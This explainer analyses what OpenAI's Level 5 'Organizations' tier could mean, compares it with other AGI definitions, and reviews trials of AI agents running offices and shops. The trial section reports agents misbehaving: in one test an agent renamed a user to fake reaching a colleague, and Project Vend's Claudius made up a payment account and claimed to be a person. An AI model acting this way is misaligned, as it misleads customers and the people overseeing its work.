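# OpenAI's Level 5, "Organizations": AI that can do the work of an organization

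## July 2024: the five-level scale and what its top tier left open

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded it in December 2015, and it became widely known in late 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Researchers dispute the exact definition of AGI, but it roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI's charter ties it to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

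In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress toward AGI. The top tier, Level 5, is called "Organizations", and OpenAI described it as "AI that can do the work of an organization".

### What Bloomberg reported

The scale became public on July 11, 2024, in a Bloomberg story that ran on Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) and on other sites, including in full on TechCentral. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had presented the levels at an all-hands meeting that Tuesday, which PYMNTS dates to July 9. Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to reaching Level 2. According to a person Bloomberg did not name, they also demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that OpenAI believed showed new skills close to human reasoning.

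Senior leaders at OpenAI had written the levels and considered them unfinished. They planned to show the levels to investors and others outside the company, collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, and perhaps adjust the tiers over time. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* attributed the scale to unnamed sources and warned that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI soon confirmed it, at least in outline, in a July 23 post on X quoted by Griffin (2024) in *5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running companies*. The company said it was developing levels to track AI progress, called them "a work in progress" and promised more soon.

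Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that describes each level in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* copied those lines. The text of Bloomberg's story describes some of the levels differently.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's document (Axios) | Bloomberg's description (TechCentral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
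| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving on a par with a person who has a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Systems that can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same phrase |

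Bloomberg's version gives a rough measure for Levels 2 and 3. The Level 2 standard, a person with a doctorate and no reference books, is vague, but one could build an exam around it. For Level 3, "several days" gives a duration for an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software or other tools. At Level 4, the two wordings describe different roles, since an AI that aids in invention is an assistant, not an inventor that comes up with innovations itself.

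The scale describes Level 5 in a single phrase, with no test, threshold, or example of an organization whose work would count. Altman went through the list again later in 2024, at an investor event held by T-Mobile. According to McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, Level 4 had by then become AI capable of new scientific discoveries, while the only change to Level 5 was the addition of "entire" before "organization".

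### Whether Level 5 is AGI

The term AGI does not appear in any of the five lines. Bloomberg's story called Agents the third tier "on the way to AGI", which places AGI above Level 3 without specifying where.

Journalists differed on where AGI fell on the scale. The Decoder matched the charter definition of AGI to Level 5. Tom's Guide also put AGI at Level 5, although its headline referred to five steps to superintelligence, a stronger form of AI that greatly outperforms the best humans across many fields. Quartz reported that OpenAI was "four steps away" from human-level AI, which also means Level 5 if the count starts from Level 1. Axios, however, called the whole list "five levels of artificial general intelligence", which, taken literally, would make the ChatGPT of 2024 a low level of AGI.

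In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, an article for Fortune, Goldman (2024) asked whether OpenAI would declare AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 when an AI helped to invent a cure for cancer, or at some Level 6 not yet on the list. Goldman also asked where superintelligence would fit, and did not guess at the answers. I think this was the right response, or at least the only one the scale's wording supports.

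Level 5 is equivalent to AGI only if "an organization" means a large one that does many kinds of work. An AI that could do all the work of a small payroll office would still be far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

### What the phrase leaves open

The most obvious gap is that the scale sets no size for the organization. A village bakery is an organization, and so is OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees in 2026. If doing the bakery's office work is enough, Level 5 could be easier to reach than Level 4, since that work rarely involves invention. If the standard is a large company, Level 5 may be by far the hardest level. Altman's later remarks don't fix a size either, because they refer to both divisions and a big company, which are very different targets. One topic of the live Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future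 of Intelligence* was when AI will mostly run entire divisions of companies. In the same conversation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), he hoped that OpenAI would be "the first big company run by an AI CEO".

The remark about an AI chief executive also concerns authority. An organization's work may mean only its tasks, such as invoices, code and customer replies, or it may also include choosing which customers to serve, spending the money and answering for the result. Reporters differed on this in 2024. The summary line of NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* described Level 5 as "akin to an autonomous organization", whereas Axios wrote that the scale did not mention AI acting on its own initiative. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in a personal capacity, describe AI entering the org chart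 "beneath, beside, and between us". An AI in any of those positions could do much of a company's work while people remained in charge of it.

OpenAI also left open how much human help a Level 5 system could receive. Tom's Guide wrote that such a system would run an organization "without human input", but OpenAI's description doesn't include that condition. Axios and Bloomberg both compared level schemes of this kind to the ones for self-driving cars, which rank how much of the job remains with the driver. Level 5 doesn't distinguish between an AI that needs a person's approval every hour and one that needs it once a year.

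The definition of Level 5 also leaves cost and quality open. An AI that did everything a law office does, but cost ten times the office's payroll or missed twice as many deadlines, could "do the work" in one sense, but no client would hire it. Level 2 specifies the kind of person to compare the system with. Level 5 would need a comparison organization, and the standard would depend on whether that was a typical one or the best in its trade. Quartz's paraphrase, AI that can perform "the same amount of work as an organization", covers volume but not quality.

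The possible readings of Level 5 differ more sharply over physical work. Hospitals, farms and haulage firms employ people to lift, cut and drive. If Level 5 includes their work, it requires capable robots as well as capable software. If not, it covers only organizations whose work can be done on a computer. Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University whom Griffin quotes, expected AI to help prototype, build and manufacture physical products one level earlier, at the Innovators stage. OpenAI's one-line descriptions of the levels don't mention robots or factories.

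The name "Organizations" suggests a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a job and pass work to one another, but the description fits a single system equally well. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on the difference between technical and organizational difficulty in AI tests, gives a reason to distinguish the two. Theories of human organizations start from the facts that people have limited attention, specialize, work in hierarchies and have their own interests. The paper raises the possibility that a workforce of AI agents would change some of these foundations. A company has both an accountant and a lawyer partly because few people are good at both jobs, so a system that was good at both might do the company's work without resembling a company.

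These six questions are largely independent. Even if each had only two possible answers, the phrase would have 64 readings.

### An invented example: the bookkeeping firm

An imaginary bookkeeping firm used to employ ten people, each working 1,800 hours a year, for a total of 18,000 hours. AI now does the work that took up 95% of those hours, or 17,100. The two people who remain spend the other 900 hours signing the accounts, handling disputes with clients and deciding which clients to take. That is about a quarter of a full-time job each.

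| Reading of Level 5 | Does the firm meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI does most of the task hours of some organization | Yes |
| AI does all the tasks | No: 900 hours remain with people |
| AI sets goals and holds authority | No: the two people choose the clients and sign |
| AI works without human input | No |
| AI does the work of a large organization | No |
| AI matches the old firm on cost and quality | Unknown without prices and error rates |
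| AI does physical work | Hardly tested: bookkeeping involves very little |
| Many agents, or one system, do the work | Either would fit the example |

Hours are a poor measure of what the two people contribute. If clients cannot use unsigned accounts, the firm can sell nothing without these two, however small their share of the time. The reading by volume is also easy to satisfy. If the firm took on about 5.3% more business with the same division of labor, the total would rise to roughly 18,950 hours and the AI's share would reach 18,000, the full workload of the original ten people. On Quartz's wording the AI would then qualify, even though it had gained no new ability and the same two people were still signing the accounts.

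### Early criticism and the case for a rough scale

Goldman suspected that the vagueness was useful to OpenAI. Being on the verge of Level 2 made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead, and leaving AGI off the list avoided a loaded word. OpenAI also had a contractual motive for leaving it off. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in 2024, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Naming the tier at which AGI began could have made the board's decision easier to predict and to contest. Goldman offered no evidence that this motive shaped the list.

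Investors were among the scale's intended readers, which raises a related suspicion that it was promotional. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) argues that OpenAI had no business model before its first popular products and instead pointed the public, partners and investors to its pursuit of AGI. This broad criticism of how OpenAI presents itself makes a promotional purpose for the levels plausible, but the company could plan to show them to investors and still use them seriously internally.

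Toubia objected that the stages, apart from reasoning, had more to do with business uses than with science, and he read the sequence as a plan to make human workers obsolete, including managers and founders. He is right that the top tier names an economic role rather than the mental ability one might expect, but a five-line list is weak evidence that OpenAI intended to replace whole organizations. Axios was milder, crediting OpenAI with trying to define its goal but warning that AI companies might be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another".

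The word "levels" implies that each tier builds on the one below, but it is hard to see why these five must arrive in sequence. Plenty of people can run errands for days at a time, as a Level 3 agent would, without being able to solve problems at a doctoral level. A cleaning company can operate for decades without inventing anything. An AI might do the work of many organizations while failing at Level 4, or produce inventions while being unable to work unsupervised for a week. On this view, the tiers are different applications of AI, and a single number cannot record progress on all of them.

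The upper tiers may also go beyond human-level AI. No individual can do the work of a large organization, so a system that could would exceed any one person in at least that respect. One form of superintelligence, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system that achieves superior performance by combining many smaller intelligences, and a Level 5 system built from thousands of agents might fit that description. This again depends on how one reads Level 5, since an AI that only equaled a ten-person bookkeeping firm would outproduce any single bookkeeper without being better than the best humans at anything in particular.

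The best reply to most of this is that OpenAI was setting a direction. A company deciding what to build next can use a rough order of goals (conversation, then reasoning, then action) without a test for each. OpenAI had also said that the list might change. The lower tiers did serve that purpose. At the T-Mobile event, about two weeks after OpenAI released its o1 "reasoning" models, Altman placed o1 at Level 2 and expected it to lead quickly to Level 3.

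The reply is weaker where OpenAI used the scale to report its own progress. Telling employees that the company was at Level 1 and nearly at Level 2 was an informal measurement, and a similar announcement about Level 5 would need an agreed meaning for the phrase. Two years later, outside researchers still had little to work from. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which proposes its own measure of self-directed behavior in AI, cites OpenAI's scale as an "internal classification" and gives Bloomberg's report of July 11, 2024 as the source.

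## How Level 5 compares with other definitions of AGI, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI defined AGI six years before it drew up the five levels, and others have proposed definitions with firmer tests. These definitions variously measure the value of work, money earned, rank among skilled adults, or scores on tests of mental ability. None of them compares AI with an organization, so an AI could reach Level 5 on some readings of that level without meeting any of these definitions.

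### The charter definition, 2018

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matched people would not qualify. The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Counting by hours worked would give more weight to shop work and driving, while counting by wages would favor medicine and law.

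Level 5 is looser than the charter definition on breadth, quality ("can do" instead of "outperform") and independence, but it may be stricter about coordinating different jobs over time. An AI might outperform professionals at most jobs when given each one separately, yet fail to track how a late delivery in March changes what a business's sales staff can promise in June. Unless "highly autonomous" rules out that failing, such a system would meet the charter definition without being able to do the work of an organization.

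The charter's definition gained legal force in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Their contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defines AGI in almost the same words, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). But the contract refers to a single "system" where the charter refers to "systems", so a collection of specialized programs, each better than people at its own kind of work, could satisfy the charter but perhaps not the contract. The difference hardly matters for Level 5, because an organization is usually a collection of specialists.

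Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, approved of the charter definition's focus on what a system achieves instead of how it works, and of economic value as a possible measure. But they pointed out that some signs of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also objected that a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, and a system able to do important work might go unused for legal or social reasons.

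### Suleyman's $100,000 test, 2023

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which, as Morris and colleagues describe it, an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. He called this a "Modern Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Suleyman's test was for "artificial capable intelligence", meaning AI that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the open world. He distinguished this from AGI.

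The test is much stricter than Level 5 about profit. A tenfold gain in six months requires growth of about 47% a month, which very few sound businesses achieve. An AI that ran a bakery's office at a modest profit for ten years would do an organization's work but come nowhere near passing. Yet an AI could pass through successful speculation, which requires no staff, suppliers or regular customers and involves very little of what organizations do. It could also pass by luck, since a bet at fair odds that pays ten times the stake wins one time in ten. A single pass is therefore weak evidence unless the rules confine the AI to ordinary trade.

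Morris and colleagues considered Suleyman's test narrower than the charter definition and warned that an AI aiming only at profit might pursue it in harmful ways. They liked its use of a long, complex task that people value. Level 5 has the same appeal because it also concerns sustained work rather than exam questions. Unlike Level 5, Suleyman's test has a pass mark.

### DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", November 2023

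Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions, including the charter's and Suleyman's, and then proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by performance (how well they do tasks compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

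| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
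| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill being tested. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must perform at least as well as the median person in the relevant group on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. In September 2023, the leading chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level in most other areas, including mathematics, so the paper rated them as Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues didn't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expected the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and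 left it to others to build a test.

A separate autonomy scale describes how people use a system. At autonomy level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, the AI is a "tool" for the dull parts of a task, and at level 2 it is a "consultant" that contributes substantially when someone calls on it. At level 3, it is a "collaborator" that shares the work equally with a person. At level 4, it is an "expert" that leads while a person gives guidance or handles some subtasks, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous "agent". Greater ability makes the higher levels practical, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving school might want a car with no automation even if perfect self-driving cars were available.

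OpenAI's and DeepMind's labels are easy to confuse. OpenAI calls its Level 3 "Agents", while DeepMind uses "agent" for level 5 on its autonomy scale. Level 5 on DeepMind's performance scale means superhuman ability.

OpenAI's scale has one number for performance, generality and autonomy. Level 2 mainly concerns performance, since it compares the AI with a person who has a doctorate, and Level 3 mainly concerns autonomy, since the system acts for days at a time. Level 5 requires some of each dimension, but OpenAI doesn't state how much. One hypothetical AI keeps accounts better than 99% of accountants, without supervision, but can do nothing else. Another is average at nearly every kind of office work but shares each decision with a manager. On DeepMind's scales, the first is a Virtuoso Narrow AI at autonomy level 5, and the second is a Competent AGI at autonomy level 3. On OpenAI's scale,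 both or neither could be Level 5, depending on how the reader interprets "the work of an organization".

This also makes it hard to say which DeepMind level corresponds to Level 5. Morris and colleagues matched the charter definition most closely to Virtuoso AGI. An organization's work might need much less skill, because organizations also employ skilled adults who are below the median. But percentiles for single tasks don't show whether a system can finish a long job. If a job has 50 steps and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes without an error only about 36% of the time. Human staff make mistakes at similar rates in many jobs, and companies survive because colleagues catch those mistakes.

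Morris and colleagues also argue that AGI should be judged by potential, not deployment. A system that has been shown to do the required tasks should qualify even if nobody has put it to work, since otherwise the law or public opinion could decide the matter. OpenAI's phrase "can do" seems to follow the same principle. But parts of an organization's work are hard to demonstrate in advance. A laboratory can check whether an AI drafts a sound contract, but it can't find out whether suppliers will give the AI credit until it starts trading. Morris and colleagues described a smaller gap between potential and practice in the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write instructions that got the best out of it.

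### The $100 billion threshold, 2023

Microsoft's license from OpenAI covered only pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft had a large financial stake in how AGI was defined. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had added a financial condition in 2023 (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI would need systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

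Futurism gives a slightly different account, in which the contract used the term "sufficient AGI" and the profits came to roughly $92 billion. A court disclosure in May 2026 supports the size of the figure, but not its use as a definition. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested.

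The threshold measures profit, while Level 5 concerns the work an AI can do. A company could earn $100 billion by selling chatbots while people ran every department, and an AI that did all the work of a food bank would earn nothing. The wording "able to generate" also makes the condition a matter of potential, like DeepMind's levels, which is awkward because a company's future profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on its technology.

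OpenAI's executives apparently also considered a far easier standard. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that they discussed declaring AGI when a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer was released. Programming is only one occupation, so this standard falls well short of most economically valuable work. It also falls short of Level 5, because even a software company needs people to decide what to build and to sell the product.

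### A score out of 100, October 2025

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", with no economic criterion. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The paper adapts such tests for AI and groups them into ten domains, each worth 10 percentage points. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

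| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

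Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could keep learning from recent experience as people do. A system with this limitation would not count as AGI under the definition, but it could still be capable of doing an organization's work. Organizations already make up for their employees' poor memories with files, databases and handover notes, and an AI can use the same aids. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the underlying abilities without such workarounds.

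"A Definition of AGI" describes its subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and warns that an AI's score on its test doesn't directly predict automation. The test compares an AI with one well-educated adult, without the specialist knowledge that many jobs require, and it doesn't count physical skills. Level 5 is looser in that an AI could run a firm's office without a sense of musical rhythm, which the test includes, but stricter in that a well-educated adult can't do the work of a law firm alone.

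The main objection to the scoring is that it averages the domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the assumption that strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would still score 90%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would bring its total to zero. This is a fair criticism of the score as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect the pass mark of 100%, which no system can reach with a gap in any domain.

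*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates the approach highly for stating exactly whom it compares AI with. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system may wait for a person's prompt before each task. For Level 5, a system that needed those prompts would be a capable office assistant but could not keep an office running.

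The scores are dated because GPT-5 was several models old by late 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from that November, still used the results from Hendrycks and colleagues, and no newer scores were found.

### One bookkeeping firm, several verdicts

Each definition gives a different result for the imaginary bookkeeping firm, where AI works 95% of the hours and two people work the rest. Suppose the AI keeps accounts as well as the median bookkeeper and can do nothing else.

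| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5, read as most of the hours of some organization | Pass | The AI does 95% of them |
| Charter definition | Fail | Bookkeeping is a small part of economically valuable work |
| Suleyman's test | Fail | Keeping accounts would not turn $100,000 into $1 million in months |
| DeepMind's Competent Narrow AI | Pass | It matches the median skilled adult at one set of tasks |
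| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Fail | It cannot do most other cognitive tasks |
| DeepMind's autonomy scale | Level 4 of 5 | The AI leads; two people guide it and do the remaining work |
| $100 billion in profit | Fail | At $200,000 a year per firm, this would take 500,000 firms a full year |
| 100% on the ten domains | Fail | Bookkeeping requires only some of the abilities |

If the AI could also practice law, write novels and design bridges, it might become a Competent AGI and come much closer to meeting the charter definition. Its result in the first row would not change, because the firm needs none of those skills.

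### OpenAI's claims about AGI in 2026

AGI became less important to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft before OpenAI's leaders began to announce that it had arrived. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI said it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The passages of the announcement that Willison quotes contain no test for the panel to apply. As late as February 2026, both companies affirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

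On April 27 they amended the agreement again. The terms announced by OpenAI (2026) extend Microsoft's license through 2032 and the payments to Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. That month OpenAI also published a new statement of principles, which puts less emphasis on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

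In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. A year later, in an interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (TIME, August 26, 2026), he predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. Outsiders might be unable to check the claim because the system would be internal, and the prediction depends on Altman's own judgment of what counts as AGI.

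Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further eight days later, at a press briefing for the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left others to decide whether Astra itself qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had arrived in pieces.

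Journalists at the launch gave different definitions of the AGI that Brockman said had arrived. Franzen (2026) quoted the charter in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Forlini's paraphrase required AI to match or beat people at all economically valuable work, where the charter says most. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes these remarks from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

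That is a little harsh, since Astra was a large advance on the models before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on a cybersecurity test. But these tests don't closely match the charter definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. GDPval results would have been more relevant to the charter than a high score in mathematics, though their omission doesn't show that Astra would have done badly.

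Altman's forecast and Brockman's remarks do not appear to mention Level 5. The launch demonstrations were also smaller in scale than an organization's work. Fried describes Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. One person might hand these jobs to an assistant, and they are closer to Level 3 on OpenAI's scale than to Level 5.

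## Trials of AI doing an organization's work, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's scale has no test for Level 5, but researchers and companies have given AI systems the work of an office, a shop or a department. The results improved as the models did, though in the best-documented trials outside simulations, people still stocked the shelves, approved decisions or stepped in when something went wrong.

### TheAgentCompany, December 2024

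TheAgentCompany, which researchers led by Carnegie Mellon University released in December 2024, tests agents in an invented software company. The company has a code repository, file storage, project tracker and chat system, and language models play the other employees. An agent gets one of 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and administration, and works on it without human help. Some tasks require it to ask a colleague for information.

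An agent scores 100% for finishing a task. If it doesn't finish, it gets half the share of points it earned, so passing three of four equal checkpoints scores 37.5%. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, did best, finishing 24% of the tasks and scoring 34% with partial credit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished about 30% in 2025. Both models were long out of date by late 2026, and newer agents would probably do much better. In one early failure, an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed in the chat system, so it renamed another user to that colleague's name.

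The test is relevant to Level 5 if the level means doing an organization's tasks. It doesn't cover running the organization, because someone else has already chosen and defined each task. Every task also starts from a fresh copy of the company, so a mistake in one task, such as a payroll error, doesn't affect the next.

### Vending-Bench and Project Vend, 2025

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested longer work in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business it published in February 2025. An agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in money and goods at the end of its runs, but lost money in its worst one. The one person who tried finished with $844. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in a later version that simulates a full year.

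Running a real shop proved harder. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell and set the prices. It could also search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and email Andon Labs for help. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

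The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which were a craze among the staff, for less than it paid. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. That discount alone produces a loss on an item with a 20% profit margin. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At the end of March it began claiming to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer.

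Claudius had more authority over stock and prices than many shop assistants do, so the trial is relevant if Level 5 includes making decisions. Claudius couldn't run the shop at a profit, even though it was about as small as an organization can be. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to please customers.

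Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the trial's second phase, describes a business that did better than in the first. Claudius, the AI agent running the business, was moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, a web browser and a list of what each item had cost. It still couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person had to check them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London.

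Anthropic also gave Claudius two AI colleagues. One, Clothius, designed merchandise and often made a profit. The other, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message, it gave the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better.

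The agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to agree to an onion contract of a kind US law has banned since 1958, until an employee warned them. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at The Wall Street Journal talked a version of the machine into giving away its entire stock.

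Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support" to move goods and resolve problems with customers. Its report doesn't include the hours people spent on this, which matter in a business this small. On a day that Seymour Cash praised, the shop took in $408.75. At a 50% margin, that leaves about $204, enough to pay for roughly five hours of a person's time at $40 an hour.

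### A shop and a café, 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna received $100,000, signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired people, according to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast episode from Komando.com.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna first gave repeated warnings, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out, although headlines said Luna had fired the employee. The article adds that Luna had difficulty acting without direct prompts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder.

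The business was doing badly by September. SFGATE's account of a visit, which Slashdot relayed, describes a shop with no customers, nothing useful for sale and rapid losses. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses, but says the employees were satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses may matter less to the shop's owner than they would to an ordinary shopkeeper.

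A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona is also struggling to make a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them running the AI costs at least as much as the café earns. Even free AI wouldn't make the café profitable at that volume, because nine sales at an assumed $8 each bring in $72, which would hardly cover rent and wages.

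Neither case shows how much of the failure the AI caused, because many human-run shops also lose money in their first months and nobody opened a matching shop with a human manager. Both businesses are evidence that an AI can keep a small organization open. But the results so far are poor if Level 5 requires the AI to match a competent human firm on cost and quality.

### NEC's division of AI agents, August 2026

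NEC, a Japanese technology company, placed its AI staff inside an existing business. On August 1, 2026, it set up a Corporate AI & Workforce Division with an AI head, an AI board, AI managers and AI employees. In *부서장도, 부서원도 AI*, written for the Korean news agency Newspim, Oh (2026) reported that there were 17 agents. In *NEC created a division run by AI agents*, Ang (2026) quoted Motoo Nishihara, NEC's chief technology fellow, as saying there were "70 or 80" by December.

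NEC's division for AI employees supports the company's finance department and corporate management. Ubergizmo's *NEC Gives AI Employees Their Own Division* (2026) describes agents that analyze management data and prepare reports for a dashboard for human executives. AI managers check the agents' work and track its cost. "Stress checks" record obstacles to the agents' work, such as vague instructions, missing permissions and waiting for a person's approval.

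The division still depends on people. IT之家's *AI扮演所有员工角色* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, explains that the agents do what they can among themselves and send people a request when they lack data, permissions or background knowledge. Humans also keep final oversight and decision-making, according to MLex's *Japan's NEC launches autonomous AI corporate unit* (2026). The division therefore comes close to Level 5 only if "the work of an organization" means a department's tasks and not authority over them.

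NEC's main result is a reduction to one-seventh, but accounts differ on what was reduced. Nishihara had heard that it was the finance department's total workload. Ubergizmo applies the figure only to the time needed for management analysis, simulations and early risk detection in a trial. The narrower version is more credible because it describes a particular test, while Nishihara was repeating what he had heard. If those analyses took up 20% of the department's time, cutting them to one-seventh would save about 17% of its total work, compared with 86% in Nishihara's version. NEC also sells AI services to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to present the division as a success.

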